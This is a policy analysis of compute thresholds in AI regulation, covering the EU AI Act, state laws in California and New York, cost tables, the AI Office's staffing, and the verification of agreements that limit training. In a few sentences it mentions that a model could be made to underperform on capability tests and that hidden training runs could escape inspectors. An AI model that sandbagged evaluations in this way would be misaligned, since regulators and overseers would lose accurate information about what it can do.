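GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 but falls below the threshold, at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that repeated GPT-4's training run today would take on the systemic-risk duties for a model more than three years behind the frontier. Moonshot has no such duties for K2.5 unless the European Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

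Moving the threshold can't fix both problems. Raising it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exempt the copy of GPT-4 but also more models like K2.5, while lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover K2.5 along with many weaker models.

Whether it is a mistake to cover the copy of GPT-4 depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a group of models that changes as the frontier moves. On that reading, the rule should gradually stop covering old models. In 2024 they described 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, as at the frontier and 10^26 as above it. The largest known training run has since reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold below the frontier very cautious and the most likely to burden developers of harmless models.

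If a law instead targets a particular dangerous ability, it should cover every model with that ability, no matter how far the model is from the frontier. The law's main failure is that it misses models like K2.5.

### The burden on developers

Testing a model, assessing its risks, securing it and reporting incidents all take staff time, which cheaper chips don't reduce. Suppose compliance takes ten people at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. This figure is invented to show how unevenly a fixed cost would fall on developers. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, except in the last row.

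| Training run | Cost of the run | Yearly compliance cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $700 million | 0.6 per cent |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 3 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 29 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP, after compute becomes ten times cheaper | $1.4 million | 286 per cent |

A compute threshold exempts small companies only while a training run at the threshold is expensive. In the last row, a company that can easily afford the run might not be able to pay for the compliance team.

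The EU's fines also weigh more on small developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, that is 30 per cent. The American states spare small developers their heaviest duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue.

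A company with several models can spread much of the cost by using the same security team, incident procedures and testing methods for all of them, although it still has to evaluate each model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, so there are fewer compliance teams than models.

### The burden on the regulator

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these two units in 2027.

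The safety unit has 40 people for the 33 models on Epoch's list, or about 1.2 people per model and 3.3 for each of the 12 developers. If the number of models reached 165 by the end of 2028, the earlier forecast's median, the unit would need about 200 people to keep the same ratio. Even if all 40 new posts went to the unit, it would have only 80 people, each responsible for about two models.

But the 165 models could come from the same 12 developers, or from about 60 if the number of models per developer stayed the same. The unit would still have 3.3 people per developer if there were 12, but fewer than one if there were 60, and many of the new developers would never have dealt with the Office before.

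These ratios are rough because Epoch's list is incomplete and includes withdrawn models. The Office's workload could also jump in August 2027, when the extension for older models ends, even if there are no new training runs.

Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported that the Office planned to hire 53 people for additional duties, including centralised enforcement of the AI Act. Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Recruiting has been slow. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. The Office has since appointed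 the adviser.

The amount of work also depends on what the Office does with each model. Asking for documents takes relatively little work. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An independent evaluation, which can include access to a model's source code, takes experts much longer. A panel of 60 outside scientists can help, but Christoph notes that few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

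Christoph compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none led to a fine in the first year. The Office, with a smaller team and a growing list of models, will probably have to choose a few to examine closely. The Commission already plans to do this to some extent, by sending fewer information requests to companies that have signed its Code of Practice.

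Banking and food regulators oversee thousands of firms, so even 60 developers is a small number by comparison. Those regulators have far more inspectors and well-established methods, whereas the methods for testing AI models are still immature. Still, a government could supervise 60 developers if it paid for enough staff, so this failure is mostly a matter of money and hiring.

### Hooker's critique

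Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She says lawmakers never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. A threshold that is too low leaves regulators with too many models to check, while one that is too high becomes "decorative".

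Choosing a good threshold would require predicting which abilities appear at which amount of compute, and Hooker thinks researchers can't do this reliably. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text much better than they predict specific skills, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. A fixed limit works for blood alcohol because alcohol affects driving ability in much the same way from year to year, whereas the relationship between compute and ability changes.

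Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are based on parameter counts, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as BLOOM if its developer uses 22 times as much text. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for Hooker's point because it matched Llama 3.1 405B with one-thirteenth of the compute.

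She also lists improvements that add little or nothing to training compute. A developer can connect a finished model to a search engine, or let users give it whole books to read. If a user gives it sensitive biological data, training compute is a poor guide to what the model can help that user do. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly in risk because of their safety training. And a product may combine several models that are each below the threshold, though the laws count each one separately.

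Hooker cites an early example of a badly placed threshold from President Biden's executive order, which set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded that limit by a factor of six, although it didn't clearly pose more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the biological limit by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

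In 2024 she objected that the thresholds covered almost none of the models in use. That objection is out of date, because at least 33 models have since passed the EU threshold and at least two have passed the American one. Her warning that capable small models would fall below the thresholds has become more relevant. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5, one of the best models available when OpenAI released it, was below the American threshold.

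Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops AI models and so has an interest in how lawmakers regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, adds that thresholds could divert safety staff from risks that already exist. Hooker would combine compute with other measures and let the threshold change over time, and neither document proposes leaving AI unregulated.

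### A first filter, and what it can't catch

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker expects too much of a compute threshold. They want it only as a first filter before evaluations. If the evaluations show that a precaution is unnecessary, the developer should be able to drop it.

They also argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. Other regulators use crude measures to decide what needs a closer risk assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a fuller risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

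Covering too many models is a fairly small problem. If a model above the EU threshold turns out to be harmless, its provider will have done some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but it can ask the Commission to remove the duties. The state laws have no such procedure, but they mostly require disclosure.

It is a much weaker reply to the complaint about missed models. A model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so better evaluations can't correct the mistake. A screening test can produce many false alarms if a more accurate test follows, but it must miss very few real cases. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch each year.

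The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. But someone in the AI Office first has to notice the model and make the case. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new evidence, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. A model that the threshold misses may therefore take more staff time than a covered one, which its developer has to report. The three state laws' definitions of a frontier model all exclude models below 10^26 operations.

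Heim and Koessler acknowledge that evaluations also have weaknesses. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company could make its model underperform on a test. Heim and Koessler prefer to use compute for the first stage partly because it is harder to manipulate.

Near the threshold, however, avoiding it costs very little. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stops at 9.9 × 10^24 instead. Using the scaling law from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the part of the model's error that training can remove rises by a factor of

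0.9^(−0.155) ≈ 1.016,

or 1.6 per cent. The developer also avoids the systemic-risk duties. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds therefore give developers another reason to find ways of using less compute. Developers already have a strong reason to do that, because compute is expensive, so the extra incentive probably matters most to those just above the threshold.

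Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, a new danger should appear first in a covered model, even if smaller models acquire it later. GPT-5 is an exception to the pattern, but it was still above the EU threshold. A fixed threshold may therefore remain useful for finding new dangers even after it no longer reliably identifies every model with known dangers.

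### Should older capabilities stay covered?

A model becomes less dangerous if society learns to defend itself against what the model can do. Heim and Pilz give the example of software flaws. A leading developer can use its best model to find and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Its larger budget also lets it run more copies of the model. By the time a small company reaches the same capability, many of the easily exploited flaws may have been fixed. Regulators could then stop supervising models with only that capability and spend the time on newer ones.

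This assumes that defenders use the time they have. A flaw stays dangerous until organisations install the fix, and many do so late. Dropping a capability from the rule therefore requires evidence that the defences work in practice, and the capability's age is poor evidence of that.

For some capabilities, defences may never catch up. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, so that even a much better model wouldn't give defenders enough protection. In that case, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous ten years later.

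Such a capability becomes more dangerous overall as it spreads. Suppose each developer that has it runs a 2 per cent risk per year of a serious leak or misuse, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance of at least one such event in a year is

1 − 0.98^n.

If each developer of a model with a given capability has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing harm with it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with 5 developers and 64 per cent with 50. The 2 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why a regulator can't dismiss a model merely because many others have the same capability.

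This argument, too, is weaker once a developer has released the parameters of a model with the capability, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can download it. Supervising the next developer to reach the same level then prevents much less harm. Heim and Pilz therefore advise governments to act early on capabilities that favour attackers, if necessary by restricting access to compute to delay the spread of those capabilities.

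The case for exempting older models is therefore strong where there are good defences against their capabilities, and weak where there aren't and few people have those capabilities yet. A single FLOP threshold can't separate the two cases, so if a regulator raised it because defences against hacking had improved, the change would also exempt models with dangerous biological capabilities.

### Agreements that limit training

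The second failure does more damage to an agreement that limits training than to a law that requires disclosure. Developers count and report their own operations under a disclosure law, and a missed model leaves the public or the regulator without some information. But a single hidden training run could defeat an agreement meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, so inspectors have to search for hidden runs, including smaller ones each year.

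*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart, describes how two governments might check that neither is secretly training a large model. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, then exclude sites too small for a large run. Operators of the remaining sites would have to show that they had too few unexplained chip-hours for such a run.

Suppose the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from reaching a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP when it is signed. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 2,900 H100s could do that much computation in 100 days. The next table shows how many chips would be enough in later years if, each year, the newest chips became 1.4 times faster and the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 or 6.

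| Years after signing | FLOP needed, falling 3-fold a year | Chips needed | FLOP needed, falling 6-fold a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 2,900 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 690 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 350 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 165 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 41 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 39 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor installations small enough for a university department. The yearly rates are very uncertain, but even a slower fall would add many sites to inspect. An agreement that kept its limit at 10^25 FLOP would be easier to check, but it would permit more capable models every year.

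Inspectors would also have to account for chip use more precisely. In a country with a million H100s, a hidden run of 7 million chip-hours would take up about 0.3 per cent of the chip-hours available in 100 days. If the compute needed fell 27-fold over three years, that share would fall to about 0.01 per cent. To rule out a hidden run, inspectors would then have to account for 99.99 per cent of the country's chip use, and even more if the country had added chips in the meantime.

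Some technical safeguards would weaken as well. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can run finished models but can't join others for a large training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. By the third year in the table, one such group could do the whole run by itself.

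Distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model, adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart note that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so monitoring may have to include fairly small data centres. They list distributed training and better algorithms among the main difficulties of verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

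Scher and Thiergart still think that governments could verify many agreements if they had the political will. Physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Whistleblowers and staff interviews can reveal a secret project whatever the size of its training run.

An agreement might also slow the fall in compute requirements, because the benefits of some new methods are apparent only in large runs. If the agreement prevented those runs, developers might discover fewer such methods, and inspectors would have more time before they had to monitor small sites. Researchers could still improve methods that work at small scale, so monitoring would probably have to expand to small sites eventually.

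## How could a rule keep pace with both trends?

A single FLOP threshold can't keep pace with both trends. A regulator who wants to cover about the same number of developers each year has to raise the threshold as compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, while one who wants to cover the same level of capability has to lower it as algorithms improve. Regulators can update the threshold regularly or use another measure, such as spending or test results, but none of these options fully solves both problems.

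### Two paths from 10^26

The number of new models above a threshold depends mainly on how far the largest training run is above it. To keep that number steady, a rule has to raise the threshold as fast as the largest run grows, which is by a factor of about 4.4 a year in Epoch AI's median scenario. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), also the source of the earlier forecast of 165 and 81 models by the end of 2028, cites a similar factor of 4 to 5 a year. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a rule has to lower it by a factor of 3 or 6 a year, depending on which of the two main estimates of algorithmic progress is right.

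| Years from the start | Raised 4.4-fold a year | Lowered 3-fold a year | Lowered 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 8.5 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, the raised threshold is about 2,300 times as high as the threshold on the 3-fold path and about 18,000 times as high as the one on the 6-fold path. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at the raised threshold would cost about $12 billion, compared with $5 million on the 3-fold path and $650,000 on the 6-fold path.

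Moving the threshold to offset one trend worsens the problem caused by the other. On the raised path, a developer can use 85 times as much compute as at the start, with better algorithms, and still be below the threshold. On the lowered paths, the number of covered models grows faster. If developers release 15 models a year in each order of magnitude, as in the earlier simple rule, the number of new models above the threshold would rise by about 17 or 21 each year, compared with 10 for a fixed threshold.

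Writing either path into law in advance would also be risky. The raised threshold would pass 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, after about 13 months. If the largest runs really had stopped growing, the law would then cover no new models.

### Updating the EU threshold

The AI Act lets the European Commission decide how far to move the threshold and in which direction. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", which the law firm Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. But the article sets no timetable. In its answers to common questions, the Commission mentions a yearly review only for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

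The words "state of the art" suggest a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. On that reading, better algorithms justify lowering it only if developers reach the frontier with less compute than before, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. If the threshold is instead meant to cover a fixed level of capability, every algorithmic improvement is a reason to lower it.

France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, and planned to brief member states that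 September.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, would cut the number of models publicly known or thought to exceed it from 33 to between two and four. Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch's list, would no longer be covered. But GPT-5, one of the most capable models of 2025, would also fall below the threshold if Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is right, and the Commission would have to designate it to keep the systemic-risk duties in place.

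In February 2026, an internal Commission document tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for that year, according to press reports summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The same document gave low priority to the qualitative criteria for designating models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold before developing those criteria, it would have to rely more on designation while companies still had little guidance on how designation works.

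By April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, but the summary does not mention the threshold.

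Some critics think a new number would not be enough. CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation in Europe, argues that thresholds based on compute alone depart from the AI Act's original, technologically neutral approach, which defined AI systems by how people use them. It recommends returning to technological neutrality.

### California's yearly review

California has a timetable for reviewing its threshold, but changing it takes a new law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which can ignore them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an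 official list of the reports due, showed no such report filed by August 2026.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power in response to opposition and replaced it with the yearly recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). This gives developers more certainty, because changing the threshold would require another bill, but the threshold could remain out of date for years after the Department recommends changing it.

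The review's stated aim supports raising the threshold. Under the statute, the definitions should apply to models "at the frontier" and to developers at the frontier, so they are not aimed at a company that catches up with an old capability. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law-firm guide, attributes the review to better computing technology and growing investment, which could bring more developers into scope. The law recognises possible risks from smaller systems, as ZwillGen, another law firm, observes, but leaves them to future legislation.

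The Department must also consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment if they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A fixed FLOP threshold is predictable and simple, and cloud companies can at least check the result. Many alternatives would track capability or the frontier better, but they do worse on at least one of these three criteria.

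### A threshold relative to the largest run

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe one that a regulator could reset every three months. The regulator would look up the largest model trained so far, and the rule would cover any model trained in the next three months that used at least a tenth of the largest model's compute.

One forecast estimates that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Its medians imply that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about 7 new models in 2025, rising to 34 in 2028. A regulator that wanted to cover fewer models could include only those within about a factor of three of the largest run, which would cover a median of 6 to 8 a year.

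The count stays steady because of how the forecast distributes compute. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is

share of training compute used by this group ÷ (largest run's share × average size of the group's models relative to the largest run).

In 2023, the group used about 90 per cent of the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data. If the largest run uses 16 per cent of the total and the average model in the group uses 40 per cent as much compute as that run, the formula gives 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14 models. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so cheaper chips and larger budgets don't change the number of models if everyone's compute grows at the same rate. If the largest run's share halved because more developers were training at that scale, the number would double to 28.

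This explains why the forecast is so uncertain. Across the four years, its 90 per cent intervals range from 6 to 35 models. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator might need more than twice as much capacity in one year as in another, even though there is no long-term growth.

With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule would no longer cover a copy of GPT-4, which solves the problem of regulating old models. But it would also miss Kimi K2.5, and the models it missed would become more capable over time. If the largest run grew 4.4-fold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell 3- to 6-fold, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold would grow 13- to 26-fold a year. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk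 comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

The threshold is also hard to measure, because the regulator needs to know the size of the largest training run in the world. Suppose a company has secretly used 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP for a run, roughly what Anthropic's data centre in Indiana could perform in 100 days. The correct threshold would then be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the one based on Grok 4. A developer could also escape the duties without changing its own model, because a competitor trained a larger one. Resetting the threshold only every three months reduces the uncertainty about who is covered, but many developers plan runs more than three months ahead.

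### A threshold in dollars

A threshold set in dollars corresponds to more FLOP as compute gets cheaper. New York's original bill required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs for a model to be covered. It also used compute costs to define which developers were covered, but Governor Hochul negotiated replacing that definition with a revenue test to match California, according to Mondaq.

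At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year, the same sum will buy 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. Cheaper chips therefore don't bring more developers under a threshold set only in dollars, but growing budgets still do, and they account for most of the growth in the largest run. In the earlier example where the price of compute halved and all ten budgets grew eightfold, a threshold of $100 million would cover six developers instead of seven.

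In a shortage, a dollar threshold would also cover smaller runs. At the B300 rents of November 2025, a run the size of GPT-5's would have cost about $92 million, just under the limit. A year later, higher rents alone would have raised the cost of the same run to $147 million, and the rule would have covered it.

New York's original combination would have worked differently, because a model had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. The cost condition makes no difference while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Starting from the November 2026 rental price of a B300, the cost would fall to that level after about three years of 1.3-fold annual progress. After that, the bill would have exempted runs costing less than $100 million that a plain 10^26 threshold covers.

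A company that owns its chips could stay under a cost threshold more easily than one that rents them. By the earlier estimates, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a renter $140 million and an owner $30 million to $60 million, if the owner spreads the purchase price over six years. A law could avoid this difference by requiring every company to price its compute at the same market rent, but someone would have to choose that rent, and advertised prices can lag well behind those in actual contracts.

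As algorithms improve, a dollar threshold misses more capability than a fixed compute threshold. Each year, a developer can buy 1.3 times as many FLOP without reaching the dollar threshold, and better algorithms make each FLOP 3 to 6 times as effective. The effective compute available to an uncovered developer therefore grows about 4- to 8-fold a year.

### Limits on hardware capacity

The United States has introduced a limit on computing capacity and repealed most of an earlier rule that used a FLOP threshold. The earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, identified "controlled models" by training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and removed it in a rule published on 19 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

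The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Under American export rules, a chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's total is about 15,800, so 12 million is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

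Both trends affect this limit too. As chips improve, a data centre needs fewer of them to reach 12 million, so more centres will need licences to serve the same customers. Better algorithms let a customer below the limit train a more capable model on the permitted hardware. A customer can also perform twice as many operations by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training, or train for longer.

Data-centre operators must do much of the measuring. They need to know how much capacity each customer can use, who owns the customer and, in some cases, whom the customer supplies with models. Centres linked closely enough to share work count together. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), however, it is unclear whether operators must add together the access they give to separate restricted customers. A company could try to stay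 below the limit by renting from several unconnected centres, though training one model across them would be harder.

### An effective-compute threshold

An effective-compute threshold counts each FLOP more heavily as algorithms improve, so it stays at about the same level of capability. To apply it, a regulator has to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, which amounts to choosing between the two lowered paths in the table above.

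Whether a real model is covered can depend on the rate chosen. The Biden administration's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, a little over two years before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which had a training compute of about 5.8 × 10^24. At 3-fold progress a year, the threshold would have fallen to about 8.4 × 10^24 by then, and K2.5 would not have been covered. At 6-fold, it would have been covered, because the threshold would have fallen to about 1.8 × 10^24.

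A public body could publish an official rate of algorithmic progress each year, as statistical agencies do for inflation. Developers would then know the adjusted threshold in advance and could still calculate their own compute totals. But an average rate would be wrong for developers whose methods are much better or worse than average. A developer with a secret improvement would be treated as average, while a university team using old methods could be covered for a weak model. The rate may also differ between small and large training runs, and no published estimate has settled by how much.

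The alternative is to measure each developer's efficiency. The developer would train small models with its own methods and with those of the base year, then compare how much compute each set needed to reach the same performance. Regulators would depend on the developer to reveal its best methods and to tune both sets of models fairly. Poor tuning would overstate the efficiency gain if it affected the old methods and understate it if it affected the new ones.

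Distillation would still be a problem. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it with efficiency gains and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. The 6-fold figure excludes distilled models. An official rate that included them would lower the threshold for every developer, even those with no stronger model to distill from.

### Regulating by revenue or by company

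A revenue test protects small companies from the cost of compliance as more of them become able to cross a compute threshold. Cheaper chips and better algorithms don't directly change a company's revenue, which is also easy to check from its accounts. The American state laws include affiliates' revenue so that a large company can't avoid the test by training its models in a small subsidiary.

The level is still a political choice. An earlier version of California's bill set it at $100 million, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. A fixed amount will cover more companies as the AI industry grows, so it may need updates too.

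In the state laws, the revenue test only reduces the duties of developers that have already crossed 10^26, and can't extend the law to a model below that threshold. A legislature could instead lower the compute threshold to follow capability and apply the heaviest duties only to companies with high revenue. This would keep the burden manageable, but it would exempt small companies with dangerous models from those duties, and could also exempt a start-up with billions from investors and no sales. Because California uses the previous calendar year's revenue, even a company with fast-growing sales may have some time before the heavier duties apply.

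Another possibility is to regulate a company and all its models once its AI development reaches a certain scale. LexisNexis mentions developer-focused governance among the options for the EU. Suppose the rule applied to any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI research. It would have covered OpenAI in 2025, whatever the size of GPT-5's final training run, because the company expected to spend about $9 billion that year. A company couldn't escape the rule by moving compute from training to experiments.

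California's law already has some of these features. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its frontier models internally. These duties cover how the company works as well as what it releases, but a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP still triggers them.

A spending threshold would miss small developers that copy published methods or distil a stronger model. The South Korean team behind A.X K2, for example, had only 512 chips. As algorithms improve, more developers of that size can reach any given capability. Meanwhile, growing budgets would bring more large companies into scope. Auditors could measure spending from a company's accounts, but they would have to separate spending on AI research from spending on computing for its products.

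### Designating models by capability

Under designation by capability, a model's test results decide whether the rule applies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach for cyberattacks, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. It orders several agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability within 60 days and gives the director of the National Security Agency the final say on which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq.

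A capability test covers any model that reaches the tested level, even if better algorithms let its developer train it with little compute, so it solves the problem of missed models more directly than any FLOP threshold. But a fixed level of capability costs less to reach every year, so the number of covered developers keeps growing. In the earlier example where all budgets and algorithms improved eightfold and prices halved, all ten developers could reach the original capability, up from three. A regulator that raised the standard to keep the number at three would again stop covering a capability it once considered dangerous.

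Some models could still escape the American order. Participation is voluntary, though according to Mondaq, companies may feel pressure to take part because refusing could harm their reputation or invite national-security scrutiny. The tests cover cyber capability, so they could miss a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. A developer might also make its model underperform on the tests. And because the tests are classified, a company can't reliably predict whether its next model will be covered, and outsiders can't check the decision.

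Another weakness of capability tests is that they need at least a partly trained model, whereas a compute threshold can identify a model before training begins. If the government first sees a model 30 days before its release, it has had no chance to reduce the risk that someone steals the model during training or that the company uses it unsafely in-house.

The EU combines the two approaches. The Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's answers on AI agents, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive for designation. Those abilities can improve without much more training compute, so the Commission can use designation to respond to changes that any FLOP threshold would miss.

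### Using two thresholds

A rule could use a low threshold for light duties and a stricter test for heavy ones. This would partly resolve the conflict, because the regulator could lower the first threshold to follow capability without imposing every duty on every developer. Kumar and Manning propose something similar: lighter duties for less risky models, along with expanded capacity for the regulator. Their other option is to exclude some models altogether.

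For instance, a developer above the first threshold might only have to report its training compute and run a standard set of tests. It would also have to do a full risk assessment if the model did well on the tests, or if training used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Kimi K2.5 could then need a full assessment because of its capabilities, while a copy of GPT-4 might not.

The light duties would have to be very cheap. Suppose they cost $100,000 per model. If the first threshold started at 10^26 and fell 3-fold a year, a run at the threshold would cost about $5 million after three years, and the duties would add 2 per cent to that cost. If the threshold fell 6-fold a year, the run would cost $650,000 and the duties would add 15 per cent. Eventually the regulator would have to stop lowering the first threshold or accept duties that cost as much as training.

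Regulators would also have to find the developers. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy groups, point out in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the EU's most demanding duties already depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verification would be much harder at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because a developer could finish a run of that size in 100 days with about 130 H100s.
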